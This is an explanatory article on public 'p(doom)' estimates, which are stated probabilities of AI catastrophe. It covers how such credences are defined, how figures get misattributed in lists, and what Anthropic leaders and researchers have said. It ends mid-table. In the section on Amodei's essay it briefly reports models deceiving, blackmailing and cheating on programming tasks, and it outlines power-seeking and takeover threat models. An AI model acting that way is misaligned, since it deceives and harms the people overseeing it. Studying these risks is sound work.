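# Public probabilities of AI catastrophe: frontier lab leaders compared with prominent academics

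## What a stated probability of AI catastrophe is

P(doom) is an informal name for a person's probability that artificial intelligence (AI) causes a catastrophe. The notation comes from mathematics, where P(A) stands for the probability of an event A. Leaders of the largest AI companies and prominent academics have answered interviewers' questions about their p(doom). Some give a percentage, while others make a near-quantitative statement, which limits the probability without giving a figure, such as "non-zero". The answers are harder to compare than they look because people have different catastrophes and time periods in mind.

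### Origin and spread of the term

Doubts about the motives behind estimates of p(doom) are about as old as the term. An early use, possibly the first, is a May 2009 comment on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and the long-term risks of AI. In it, the programmer Tim Tyler wondered why people had so consistently overestimated p(doom) and suggested that some of them might be seeking attention. He meant the end of the world in general, and the term only later came to mean doom from AI.

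For years the term was slang among the forum's readers and AI researchers. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong*, an essay critical of the concept, dates its rise to 2023, when researchers signed an open letter about the dangers of AI development. That December, the New York Times called it a "morbid new statistic". *Stop trusting the extinction math*, by the journalist Amanda Shendruk (2026), quotes that phrase and objects that it is not a statistic. The term reached general news in September 2026, when a researcher resigned from the AI company Anthropic with a public warning. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, replied that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%.

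### Credence and frequency

Forecasters base a chance of rain on past cases. *What does "Chance of Rain" really mean?* (Marsh, 2007) explains that a 30% chance of rain from the US National Weather Service means a 30% chance that at least 0.01 inch falls at a particular point during a set period, typically twelve hours. Forecasters have records of many days with similar conditions and can count how many were wet. If rain fell on about 30 in every 100, the forecast was good. If it fell on 60, the method is flawed and forecasters can correct it.

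Nobody can estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe by counting past cases, because there are none. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, draw a contrast with car insurance. An insurer estimates one driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, which statisticians call a reference class. Extinction by AI has no reference class, or at least none similar enough to be much use.

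Philosophers call this difficulty the problem of the single case, and it is much older than AI. If a probability were just the share of actual trials in which something happened, a fair coin tossed exactly once would have a probability of heads of either 0 or 1, and a coin never tossed would have none. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* gives the 2020 US presidential election as an example of an event that cannot be repeated. It still seems natural to give each candidate some probability of winning. The probability of such an event has to mean something other than a frequency.

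What it usually means is a credence, which is a degree of belief expressed as a probability. The classic way to define one, due to the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti, uses a bet. Suppose a ticket pays £1 if an event happens and nothing if it does not. A person holds a credence of 10% in the event if 10 pence is the price at which they would as soon buy the ticket as sell it. At that price a buyer has a 10% chance of gaining 90 pence and a 90% chance of losing 10, and the two balance:

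0.10 × 90 − 0.90 × 10 = 0

Offered the ticket at 5 pence, the same person would want to buy. At 20 pence they would rather sell.

Someone with a credence of 10% in an AI catastrophe is as confident that it will happen as they would be of drawing the single black ball from a bag of ten while blindfolded. Credence can also be measured through betting, but a bet that someone actually places can be a poor guide to what they believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a man in Britain who bet during the solar eclipse of August 1999 that the world would end. He stood to win a million pounds, which he could not have spent. The standard solution is to ask only what price the person regards as fair for the bet, whether or not any money changes hands.

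Someone who holds that 10% credence must also give 90% to no such catastrophe happening, and at most 10% to any narrower event that would count as one. On the most permissive view, de Finetti's own, a rational person needs little more than this kind of consistency and a rule for revising credences when new evidence arrives. Two people with the same evidence could then hold 1% and 90% without either making a mistake. Stricter philosophers think the evidence narrows the range of reasonable credences, in some versions to a single correct value, but they have no agreed way to work out that value for AI catastrophe.

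A credence is primarily a fact about the person who holds it, but a well-informed person's belief is also some evidence about the world, to the extent that their judgement on the subject is good. Cosmos Institute therefore seems to go too far in arguing that these probabilities convey nothing about the world because no outside check could show them to be wrong. Still, stating a belief as a percentage adds nothing to the judgement behind it. Shendruk calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign", which is roughly right about where such numbers come from, though it does not follow that every hunch is worthless.

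The same figure can also stand for different states of knowledge. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), a p(doom) of 10% inside a lab can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, while people outside hear it as they would hear Boeing's head of safety announce a one-in-ten chance that the next generation of aircraft ends in catastrophe. Both are 10% under the betting definition. That definition leaves some room for vagueness, since a person might buy the ticket only below 5 pence and sell it only above 30. A speaker who answers with a range may be describing a similar gap.

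### Event, horizon and condition

*A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow* (Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues, 2005) points out that members of the public interpret a chance of rain in contradictory ways because the bare percentage does not specify what class of events it refers to. The weather service has a definition that people can look up, but P(doom) has no standard one. A listener has to work out three things from the speaker's own words: the event (the outcome the number refers to), the horizon (the period within which it is supposed to happen), and the condition (whatever the speaker takes as given).

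News organisations define the event differently. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) defined p(doom) as the probability that superintelligent AI, which far exceeds human ability in nearly every intellectual task, destroys humanity. A later Axios explainer, *Here's how AI could kill us all*, says that some people mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. Speakers mostly mean one of three kinds of event.

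Extinction means that no humans are left. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) imagines coming to believe in a 30% chance that AI "would kill us all within five years". This is not his own estimate, but the wording is a good model because it makes both the event and the time period clear.

Permanent loss of human control is a different outcome. People might go on living, perhaps comfortably, but AI systems would decide what happens and people could never regain control. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board in September 2026, wrote that if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment (methods for making an AI pursue the goals its makers intend), he expects them to lose control of it permanently. In his next sentence, which Axios also quotes, he says less definitely that "most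 people could die" in that case. Recording his expectation of lost control as a forecast of extinction would change its meaning.

Some forecasts cover very bad outcomes that most people would survive. The economist Tim Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, describes a project called the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, which involves the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock and covers disasters of several sizes, up to the death of 10% of the world's population. Its forecasters put the chance that AI kills roughly a billion people by 2050 at less than 5%. Survivors could check that forecast afterwards, but Harford observes that the usual method, setting a deadline and waiting, works less well when the prediction is that everyone dies.

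Whether two speakers disagree depends on these distinctions. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has given a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", without defining the event further. He could hold exactly the same views as Hubinger, whose figure is more than 10% for extinction. But the forecasters in Tetlock's project disagree with Hubinger if their event is the death of a billion people or more. That event includes extinction, and 2050 is well beyond the decade Hubinger's figure covers, so their probability would be at least as high as his if they shared his views, but it is less than half as high.

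Time horizons are easily lost when probabilities are restated. Shendruk correctly quotes Hubinger's words "within the next decade", but a few lines later gives the estimate as a greater than 10% chance "by 2030". That shortens the period from ten years to about four, and if a 10% risk were spread evenly over the decade, only about 4% would fall in the shorter period. She also defines p(doom) as the probability of extinction and then lists Amodei at 10–25%, although he described the event to Axios as things going really badly.

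A stated probability may also be conditional on superintelligence being built. Suppose a speaker thinks there is a 50% chance that someone will build superintelligence this century, and a 20% chance that it will cause a catastrophe if they do. The probability of a catastrophe by that route is then 0.5 × 0.2, or 10%. If an interviewer asks for p(doom) without asking about the condition, the speaker could honestly answer 20% or 10%.

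### The speakers

Three companies appear throughout the public record. OpenAI, run by Sam Altman, makes ChatGPT. Anthropic, founded in 2021 by former OpenAI staff including Amodei, makes Claude. Google DeepMind, run by Demis Hassabis, makes Gemini. All three are frontier labs, meaning they develop the most capable AI systems, and people at all three have said publicly that those systems might one day cause a catastrophe.

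The academics who come up most often are Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun. They shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, for their work on deep learning, the technique behind current AI. Hinton is an emeritus professor at the University of Toronto, Bengio teaches at the Université de Montréal and LeCun at New York University. "Academic" is a slightly loose word for them, because Hinton worked at Google until 2023 and LeCun was chief AI scientist at Meta before he founded his own company, AMI Labs.

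### Calibration and sincerity

A probability that one of these people gives in an interview may not be calibrated or sincere. Forecasters are calibrated if, over many forecasts, events happen about as often as their stated probabilities imply. Cosmos Institute gives the example of expert forecasters who assign 17% to a variety of events and see about 17% of them come true. A stated probability is sincere if it matches the speaker's actual credence. The philosopher Bernard Williams drew a similar distinction between two virtues, Accuracy and Sincerity. As Levine summarises them in *Bernard Williams on truth as a virtue of the humanities*, Accuracy is the effort to find out what is true, and Sincerity is telling other people what one believes.

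A speaker can be sincere without being accurate, or the reverse. Someone who honestly reports a 10% credence in each of a thousand disasters, of which ten then happen, is sincere but badly calibrated. Harford tells a story that helps illustrate the opposite case, about a court astrologer whom Louis XI of France planned to execute. When Louis asked him to predict his own death, the astrologer said he would die three days before the king, hoping to stay alive. If the king had happened to die three days after him, the prediction would have been insincere but correct.

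## Finding and recording the original statement

Most readers see p(doom) estimates in headlines or lists, as a percentage beside someone's name. The event, time horizon and condition are usually missing, and occasionally the name is wrong. Comparing the estimates requires going back to the recording, transcript or post in which the speaker gave each figure, and writing down the details in a standard form.

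### Tracing a figure to its source

Social media posts are the easiest to trace. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), a round-up of warnings from AI researchers, embeds each post with its time and any earlier post it answers, although it cuts some longer posts short. Interviews take more work. A transcript with timestamps and speakers' names lets a reader jump to the word "doom", but the whole question and answer are worth reading because the event and condition are often in the question, and speakers tend to qualify a number after giving it.

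Sometimes the closest source that can be found is a news story. Bengio's best-known figure comes from a July 2023 interview with Background Briefing, an Australian radio programme. Manifold's *P(Doom)*, a page on a site where users bet on future events, reproduces the key passage from the news report. The reporter quotes Bengio for the result, "around, like, 20 per cent", but paraphrases the assumptions behind it. Only the quoted words should be recorded as Bengio's, with a note that the rest is the reporter's account.

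### The record

A full record has ten fields besides the speaker's name. Here they are for Hubinger's estimate. The wording comes from Zeteo's embedded copy of his post, and his job title comes from Fox LA's *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*.

| Field | Entry for Evan Hubinger |
|---|---|
| Exact words | "AI could kill all humans", followed by "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade" |
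| Job at the time | Alignment science lead at Anthropic |
| Date said | 8 September 2026, US time |
| Venue | A public post on X |
| Question asked | None. He was answering a post by Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic |
| Event | AI kills all humans |
| Horizon | Ten years, to about September 2036 |
| Condition | None stated |
| Form | Lower bound (more than 10%) |
| Independent impression? | Unclear |

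Fox LA reports that Hubinger wrote the post on Tuesday, which was the 8th, but Zeteo's copy is timestamped 1:27 a.m. on 9 September. Both dates are right if the timestamp is in UTC, because it was then still Tuesday evening in the United States.

The condition is easier to get wrong. In a follow-up, Hubinger said he was worried about superintelligence arising from AI that improves itself, and thought the risk from present models was low. His figure still shouldn't be recorded with the condition "if superintelligence is built", because it is for the next decade as it actually turns out and already allows for the chance that nobody builds superintelligence by then.

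The last field records whether the figure is an independent impression, which a person reaches by their own reasoning before allowing for the views of others, or an all-things-considered estimate, which does allow for them. Wikipedia's *P(doom)* gives both for Hinton, from the same 2024 question-and-answer session. His independent impression was more than 50%, and his all-things-considered estimate was 10–20%. A reader who found the two figures in different articles might think he had changed his mind. Hubinger's word "personally" separates his view from Anthropic's, but that view could be either kind of estimate.

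Each entry must give the job the speaker held when they made the statement. Christiano is on OpenAI's board now, but the 50% that Wikipedia lists for him dates from the spring of 2023, after he had left the company and before he returned. Listing it under his current title would make it look like an estimate from a frontier lab leader. Wikipedia's label for him, head of research at the US AI Safety Institute, is also wrong for that date, because the government set up the institute later in 2023.

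Few interviewers ask a question that specifies the event, horizon and condition. One exception is the *Interview Series On Risks From AI*, for which the interviewer wrote to AI researchers in 2011. One of his standard questions asks for the probability of human extinction within 100 years as a result of AI that can modify itself. He restates it in mathematical notation, using a vertical bar for "given", to make clear that respondents should assume someone has created such an AI and that nobody can prove it safe.

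### Published lists

Several people and organisations have compiled lists of estimates. These lists are useful for finding statements, but none replaces the record above.

Wikipedia's table of these probabilities is probably the most widely copied. Volunteer editors maintain it, and it lists a name, a value, notes and a reference for each person. It grew from 21 people in May 2025 to about 40 in November 2026, including lab leaders, academics, journalists and a live streamer. At some point after March 2026, the editors added a column for dates. The table has no columns for the event, time horizon, condition or question asked, so these appear only if an editor puts them in the notes.

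The notes in Wikipedia's table can help explain its figures. In August 2025, the table listed Richard Sutton, another computer scientist with a Turing Award, at 0%. According to the note, this was because he did not consider human extinction necessarily bad. That is an opinion about whether extinction would count as doom, and it doesn't show how likely he thought extinction was. Editors had removed him by March 2026, but the table then listed Roko Mijic, an internet writer, at −60% to −50%. Mijic had posted that his p(doom) was "negative 50%". A probability can't be negative. He may have meant that AI makes the world safer, but that would be a change in risk.

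PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI, publishes a *List of p(doom) values* that ends with an appeal to join the group. Each percentage links to its source, so the list is useful for tracing original statements. PauseAI warns that people define doom differently and often leave out the time horizon. The list ranks individuals' estimates alongside survey averages and, for scale, dangers such as a shark attack or one pull of the trigger in Russian roulette. The roulette comparison is vivid but a little misleading, because its odds are known. The list includes only one of the three chief executives introduced earlier, omitting Altman and Hassabis.

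Simon Fraser University's chart *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position* accompanies a book on extinction risk by William Leiss and Richard Smith. It sorts people into four groups, from "tractable" to "near-certain", by their reasoning about whether outside controls on AI can be sufficient. This is more informative than a ranking because two people can reach the same number for different reasons. But the compilers have to judge each speaker's reasoning, which is harder to check than a percentage. They record ranges without reducing them to single numbers, and they flag people who lead or co-founded frontier AI companies as having a conflict of interest. They describe the flag as an observation about professional constraints, not an accusation of dishonesty.

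*AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* is the closest thing to a proper set of records. It appears on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book whose authors believe superintelligence would kill everyone. It quotes the speakers directly and gives the year and, in at least one case, the question. It is meant to show that concern about catastrophe is widespread, so it is a better source for what worried experts have said than for the range of expert opinion.

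### How errors arise

Summaries can credit a probability to the wrong speaker. In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sundar Pichai*, from June 2025, Fridman says his own p(doom) is about 10% and asks Pichai, the chief executive of Google, for his. Pichai calls the underlying risk "pretty high" but gives no number. People summarising the interview have credited him with the 10%. This mistake is easy to make when searching transcripts for percentages, because the transcript has Pichai's name in its title. Wikipedia's editors cite the same transcript and correctly attribute the 10% to Fridman.

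Something similar happened to Hubinger. Coxon had written, without giving a probability, that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone "by the end of the decade". Hubinger's reply gave a probability and a longer horizon. The headline of Chen's article, *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon* (2026), combines Hubinger's probability with Coxon's deadline and attributes both to Coxon. Shendruk's "by 2030" may have the same origin. The body of Chen's article has the right speaker and horizon, but it quotes Hubinger as saying "no plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", when he had written that Anthropic did "not yet have a plan". Briefly's *Shut It Down* (2026) names Hubinger as the speaker but describes him as a former employee, apparently confusing him with Coxon, who had left.

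Errors in dates are harder to notice. Wikipedia's table dates the estimate of Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, to 23 May 2025. He gave it in a written interview in 2011, and If Anyone Builds It also gives that year. The table's own reference dates the interview to 17 May 2011 and gives 23 May 2025 as the date the page was retrieved. Whoever filled in the new date column seems to have copied the wrong date. The error makes an answer that Legg gave more than a decade before ChatGPT look like his opinion of recent systems.

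Amodei's entry in the table pairs an old number with a recent source. It lists 10–25%, dated September 2025, and cites an Axios article from that month, but he told Axios 25%. The range was already in the table in May 2025, when its source was a New York Times article from December 2023. Editors appear to have replaced the reference without changing the value, so the lower end of the range looks nearly two years newer than it is.

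Wikipedia's table listed Bengio at 20% in May 2025, at 50% in August 2025 and March 2026, and at 20% again by November 2026. The editors cited the same July 2023 news report throughout. In that report, 50% is Bengio's probability that AI reaches human-level capabilities within a decade, one of the assumptions from which he derived the 20%. Most likely, one editor mistook the assumption for the result and another later corrected it. Anyone who compared copies of the page without opening the source could have concluded that Bengio became much more worried in mid-2025 and then calmed down.

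Conditions and time horizons can also disappear when a list is updated. An early version of PauseAI's list described Hinton's figure as the chance of extinction in the next 30 years if AI is unregulated. What seems to be a later version described it as the chance that AI wipes out humanity in the next 20 years, with no mention of regulation. The current version gives neither a period nor a condition, and instead mentions that he recently said "Kinda 50-50" about good outcomes for humanity. Hinton may well have said different things on different occasions, which is a reason to record each statement separately. With only one entry per person, the compiler has to overwrite one statement with another.

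### What to enter as a number

A single figure can be recorded as a number, along with any "about" or "roughly". A range should be recorded as its two ends, not its midpoint. Legg answered "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and added that he did not think anybody had a good estimate. He gave neither the ordinary average of those figures, 27.5%, nor their geometric mean, about 16%, which many forecasters prefer for probabilities that differ by a large factor.

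Some ranges listed as a person's estimate come from remarks about other people's estimates. Wikipedia's table listed Holden Karnofsky, a former head of the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, at 50% in March 2026 and later at 10–90%. The later entry cites a 2022 essay in which he wrote that he had little sympathy for anyone who put the odds of AI takeover in a particular scenario below 10% or above 90%. He was criticizing other people's overconfidence. His own probability was probably between 10% and 90%, but the remark does not make 50% his estimate.

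A record of a bound should include its direction. Hubinger's "more than 10%" could mean 11% or 60%, and Shendruk loses that information when she describes it as a one in ten chance. Bounds that exclude almost nothing are better left in words. Wikipedia's editors write ">0%" for Altman and Hassabis, which would be true whether they thought the chance was one in a billion or 99%, but looks like a very low estimate in a column of percentages.

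Comparisons should also be recorded in words. Wikipedia lists LeCun's probability as "<0.01%", with a note that quotes him as thinking doom "less likely than an asteroid wiping us out". To convert that into a percentage, a compiler has to decide how likely such an asteroid strike is and over what period. Unless LeCun also gave the figure himself, it is the estimate of whoever did the conversion.

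Refusals are the easiest entries to miss because there is no number to copy. Jason Wolfe, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in response to Hubinger that he did not know his probabilities of literal extinction, but that humanity would be "quite lucky" to avoid all the ways AI could go badly. Entering him as zero would be wrong, and leaving him out would hide that he is worried. His record should have "declined to give a number" under form and quote his words in full. Any average of the remaining figures describes only the people who were willing to give one.

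## What Anthropic's leaders and researchers have said

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has given probabilities of an AI catastrophe since at least 2023. His figures have stayed between 10% and 25%, with no time frame. In September 2026, after a colleague resigned, several Anthropic researchers made shorter and starker statements, and one of them gave a probability of human extinction within ten years.

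### Dario Amodei's figures

In July 2023, Amodei put the chance "that this will go wrong" at "maybe 10% or 20%". The remark appears in Oreskovic's Fortune article *A.I. could become too independent for us to control* (2023). "This" seems to mean AI development as a whole, and "go wrong" could mean almost anything from a serious accident to extinction.

The better-known range of 10–25% was in print by December of that year and probably comes from a podcast interview that autumn, The Logan Bartlett Show's *EP 82*. As usually quoted, it is Amodei's estimate of the chance that something goes catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation, whether the AI itself causes it or people misuse the technology. That is more specific than "go wrong", but such a catastrophe could still leave most people alive.

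His next well-documented figure dates from 17 September 2025, when Jim VandeHei, chief executive of the news outlet Axios, asked for his p(doom) at an Axios summit in Washington. "I really hate that term," Amodei replied. According to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025), he then gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75% chance that they go "really, really well". The article defines p(doom) as the probability that AI destroys humanity, but Amodei had objected to the term and described the outcome in his own words, so his 25% should be recorded under his description rather than the article's definition.

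The two percentages add up to 100%, which leaves no room for a future in which AI is moderately good, or good for some countries and bad for others. It seems more likely that Amodei was dividing the possibilities roughly in two for a live audience than that he believes such a powerful technology will push the world to one extreme or the other. If he was simplifying, his 25% includes some middling outcomes, and his figure for a true catastrophe would be lower.

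Axios adds that Amodei had publicly given the 25% figure before, but in 2023 it was the upper end of a range. His remarks on stage don't show whether he had become more worried by 2025 or picked one number because he was asked for one.

### The January 2026 essay

On 26 January 2026, Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay on the dangers of what he calls powerful AI, meaning systems that are smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can work on their own for days or weeks, and can run as millions of copies. He thought such systems could be as little as one or two years away. He describes the odds in words rather than the percentages he had used earlier, and warns that nothing in the essay "is intended to communicate certainty or even likelihood".

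The essay still helps explain the percentages by showing why he rejects both very low and very high ones. He begins with an argument for near-certain doom, in which developers train a model on many different tasks, such as writing an app or designing a drug. Gaining power helps with nearly all of them, so the model learns to seek power in general. It then treats the real world as one more task and takes control from people.

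Amodei objects that this is a vague argument about incentives that its supporters mistake for a proof. He thinks people who do not build AI systems every day underestimate how often neat predictions about those systems fail. The argument also assumes that a model pursues a single goal, whereas Anthropic's researchers have found that models pick up a wide range of humanlike motivations from the text they learn from.

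He does accept a weaker version of the argument. Models already behave in ways their developers did not intend, including deception, blackmail and cheating on programming tasks. He expects some unintended behaviours to be persistent, and some of those to be destructive. As models become more capable, the harm could grow from a few individuals to humanity as a whole. In one of his examples, a model concludes that it is playing a video game and that the way to win is to defeat every other player by exterminating humanity.

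He concludes that misalignment is "a real risk with a measurable probability", though he does not think first principles show it to be inevitable or even probable. Nobody knows how to measure that probability, so he presumably means that it is too large to ignore. This reasoning supports a figure somewhere in the middle, but it gives no reason to choose 25% over 5% or 50%.

Misalignment is also only one of the five dangers he lists. The others are terrorists and similar groups using AI for mass destruction, a dictator or company using it to seize power, severe economic disruption, and the side effects of very rapid change. He does not say which of these his earlier percentages included. If a dictator used AI to rule the world permanently, things would surely have gone really, really badly, but humanity would not be extinct, and the AI might be doing what its owner wanted.

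One sentence in the essay comes close to an overall estimate. If people act "decisively and carefully", Amodei writes, the risks can be overcome, and "I would even say our odds are good". Axios summarised the essay the other way round, as a warning of civilisation-level damage without "smart, speedy intervention". The two are compatible because they have opposite conditions. An overall probability would combine them:

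P(catastrophe) = P(people act well) × P(catastrophe if they do) + P(people do not) × P(catastrophe if they do not)

Someone could think the odds are good if people act carefully and still hold a p(doom) of about 25%. As an invented example, if there is a 60% chance that people act carefully, and the probability of catastrophe is 10% if they do and 50% if they don't, the total probability is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 26%. The essay therefore gives no reason to think Amodei had become more optimistic since the summit.

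### Amodei's statements later in 2026

The 10–25% range came up again when Emily Chang interviewed Amodei for Bloomberg's programme *The Circuit*. She told him that he had said there was roughly a 10 to 25% chance of "civilizational collapse", and asked whether something Anthropic built might cause it. A photograph caption in Egypt Independent dates the interview to 30 April, and Bloomberg released the programme on 10 June as *Inside Anthropic, the $965 Billion AI Juggernaut* (2026).

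He answered that he certainly hoped not. He attributed "that probability" to the technology itself and to the number of countries and companies able to develop it, since others would take over if one stopped. Chang pointed out that nobody would board a plane with a 25% chance of crashing. "That's right. 25% is too high," he said, adding that Anthropic was trying to make it much lower.

Amodei accepted the range in this exchange, but Chang supplied both the numbers and the phrase "civilizational collapse". A summary published with the transcript of the longer version, Bloomberg Originals' *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), says he "estimated" a 10–25% chance of collapse, but it would be safer to say he did not dispute it. The interview is decent evidence that he still held roughly his 2023 view, but only weak evidence that he would choose the word "collapse" himself.

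In September 2026, within days of the resignation described below, Amodei gave an interview to CBS. CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026) quotes him in its headline as saying that "for too long the industry lied" about the risks. A companion article, CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI is a "warning* (2026), reports that he called the speed of progress a "warning sign that we need to slow down". These remarks sound more urgent than the January essay, but they are about what the industry should do. Someone could call for a slowdown with a p(doom) of 25%, 10% or 2%, so the remarks should not be recorded as a new or higher estimate.

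The event in Amodei's statements has changed somewhat, from AI going wrong, to a catastrophe on the scale of civilisation, to things going really, really badly, and then to Chang's civilisational collapse. All four suggest a very large disaster, but not necessarily extinction. Because the descriptions are so loose, the steady range of 10–25% is poor evidence that his opinion stayed the same. He could have become less worried about extinction and more worried about dictators without changing the number.

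### Two other co-founders

Jack Clark, another of Anthropic's founders, was on stage with Amodei at the 2025 summit. Speaking at Oxford in May 2026, he used the phrase "non-zero chance" for the possibility of catastrophe. People usually use that phrase for risks they think deserve attention, which suggests that Clark takes the danger seriously. But it could describe any probability above zero, so it doesn't show whether his estimate is higher or lower than Amodei's.

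On Lenny's Podcast in July 2025, Benjamin Mann, another co-founder, put the probability of an existential catastrophe or some other extremely bad outcome from AI at 0–10%. The lower end of his range, like "non-zero", is not very informative. The upper end equals the lower end of Amodei's range, so if the two men had similar events in mind, 10% was the only figure they could both accept.

Mann's range, which was 10% at most, also conflicts with a later estimate by Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's alignment science lead. Fourteen months after Mann, Hubinger put the probability of extinction within ten years at more than 10%. Mann's event includes extinction and has no time limit, so if the two agreed, his probability would be at least as high as Hubinger's. Differences in definition therefore cannot explain the gap. Either the two disagree, or events in those fourteen months would have raised Mann's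 estimate.

### Older estimates from Jan Leike and Holden Karnofsky

Two people now at Anthropic made their best-known statements before they joined. One is Jan Leike, who gave his p(doom) as 10–90% in 2023, when he led alignment research at OpenAI. He moved to Anthropic in 2024.

Leike's range of 10–90% runs from odds of 9 to 1 against doom to 9 to 1 in favour, an 81-fold difference. It still excludes the estimates of anyone who is confident that AI will be safe, or confident that it will not. Leike apparently meant that he did not know and thought the danger was serious, which a single figure such as 50% would have conveyed less well.

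Holden Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, also used 10% and 90% in August 2022, but as the limits beyond which he considered other people overconfident about an AI takeover. The limits applied to a scenario in which someone very soon develops AI powerful enough to transform the world, using methods like those of 2022. At the time, he was co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy. He is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, who is Dario's sister.

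That condition affects any comparison with other figures. Someone who gave that scenario a 50% chance, and takeover within it a 20% chance, would put takeover by that route at only 10%. They would still be within Karnofsky's limits, which apply to the 20%.

Leike's and Karnofsky's statements both predate AI agents that can complete a day's programming on their own, as well as the evidence about misbehaving models that Amodei relies on in his essay. Their views may have moved in either direction since.

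### The posts of September 2026

The statements that brought p(doom) to the general public began when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. He announced his departure the same day in a series of posts on X, accusing both companies of "gambling with our lives" by racing to build self-improving superintelligence. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, reports that Coxon wrote that staff at OpenAI had not fully absorbed what was at stake, while staff at Anthropic understood it but believed they had to build superintelligence first because no rival would behave as responsibly.

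News reports disagree about the day. Fox Business says Sunday, Nolan says Monday and Zeteo says Tuesday. It was almost certainly Tuesday, 8 September, because Zeteo's copy of his central post is timestamped 12:04 a.m. on the 9th, apparently in UTC like Hubinger's.

In that post, Coxon wrote that AI developers sincerely think their technology "could kill us all by the end of the decade" and that executives soften their language in public. He was describing other people's beliefs and gave no probability of his own, and "could" might mean a 1% chance or a 50% chance. In later posts, he suggested that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable.

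Hubinger replied 83 minutes later, in the post used as the example record in the previous section. He wrote of his colleagues that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" and put his own estimate at more than 10% within the next decade. He said Coxon was correct, but his deadline was about six years later than Coxon's. Some news reports left out this difference.

In his follow-up, quoted by Fox Business, Hubinger cited Anthropic's latest risk report for the view that present models pose little risk. He saw the danger in superintelligence arising from "recursive self-improvement", in which AI repeatedly builds better AI. He wrote that this was happening faster than the company had expected.

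The clarification changes how the risk is spread over time but does not reduce his estimate. If today's models are nearly harmless, most of his 10% or more has to come from systems that do not exist yet. The chance of extinction would then be very small at first and rise sharply if self-improvement led to superintelligence. He did not say when he expected that. Dividing the risk evenly between the years would contradict his account of where it comes from, which is another reason not to convert his figure into one for 2030.

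Nolan compares Hubinger's figure with a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, in which the typical respondent also gave 10% when asked specifically about humanity losing control of advanced AI. Hubinger's view is considerably more pessimistic, however, because the survey's question was broader. It covered extinction and equally severe outcomes, and it set no deadline. A respondent who expected the danger to arrive in 2080 could have answered 10%, while Hubinger's estimate covers only the period up to 2036.

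Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, posted the same night. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* quotes him as writing that AI developers believe their technology "could cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", and that this could happen "in the next few years". He said researchers have no reliable way to align AI systems, only methods that nudge them towards better behaviour. According to Nolan, Marks was writing in a personal capacity. He described a broader outcome than Hubinger did, over a shorter period, and gave no probability.

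Marks also wrote that concern generally increases with seniority. He was in a good position to notice this, but public estimates are not enough to confirm it. Amodei's 25% fits the pattern, but Mann's range of 0–10% does not, and most junior staff have given no number. An anonymous survey of employees would be a better test if it asked everyone about the same event and deadline.

Anna Wang, a member of Anthropic's technical staff who previously worked at Google DeepMind, posted around midday on Wednesday, also in a personal capacity, "This is a common sentiment amongst my peers." Zeteo's copy shows that she was responding to Coxon's opening post, which accuses the companies of irresponsibility and does not mention everyone dying. Her "this" may refer to that accusation, so her post is not clear evidence that many researchers expect extinction. She also said that there is not yet a viable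 scientific plan for dealing with AI that improves itself, a clearer claim that is closer to Hubinger's.

### Executives and researchers compared

The leaders, Amodei and Mann, were both answering an interviewer, and were talking about very bad outcomes in general, at any time. Coxon, Hubinger and Marks wrote unprompted about extinction or something close to it, within periods of a few years to ten years. Their posts sound far more alarming than "really, really badly", and much of the difference comes from how specific they are about the outcome and the timing.

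Amodei may be less worried than Hubinger, even though his 25% looks higher, because it covers every outcome he regards as very bad and Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% covers only extinction within ten years. For the two to agree, extinction within ten years would have to account for more than 10 of Amodei's 25 percentage points, or over 40% of the probability he gives to very bad outcomes. The rest would have to cover every other disaster on his list, as well as any later extinction. Someone could hold that view if they expected superintelligence soon and thought losing control of it would usually be fatal. At the lower end of Amodei's range, 10%, the two cannot agree even if every very bad outcome is extinction within the decade.

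The researchers who posted were not a random sample of Anthropic's staff either. People who agree with a resigning colleague have more reason to reply in public than people who think he is exaggerating, who may not want to argue with him in front of millions of readers. Drake Thomas, another employee, also posted, insisting that the fear was real. The posts show that some senior safety researchers at the company seriously worry about extinction, but not how common that worry is or what probability the average employee would give.

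The table lists the statements that include figures, in date order. David Duvenaud, a former head of one of Anthropic's safety teams, gave his estimate after returning to academia, so it belongs with the academics' estimates.

| Speaker and job at the time | Date | Figure | Event | Horizon or condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy | August 2022 | Considers views below 10% or above 90% overconfident | AI takeover | If transformative AI arrives very soon |
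| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | July 2023 | "Maybe 10% or 20%" | "This will go wrong" | None |
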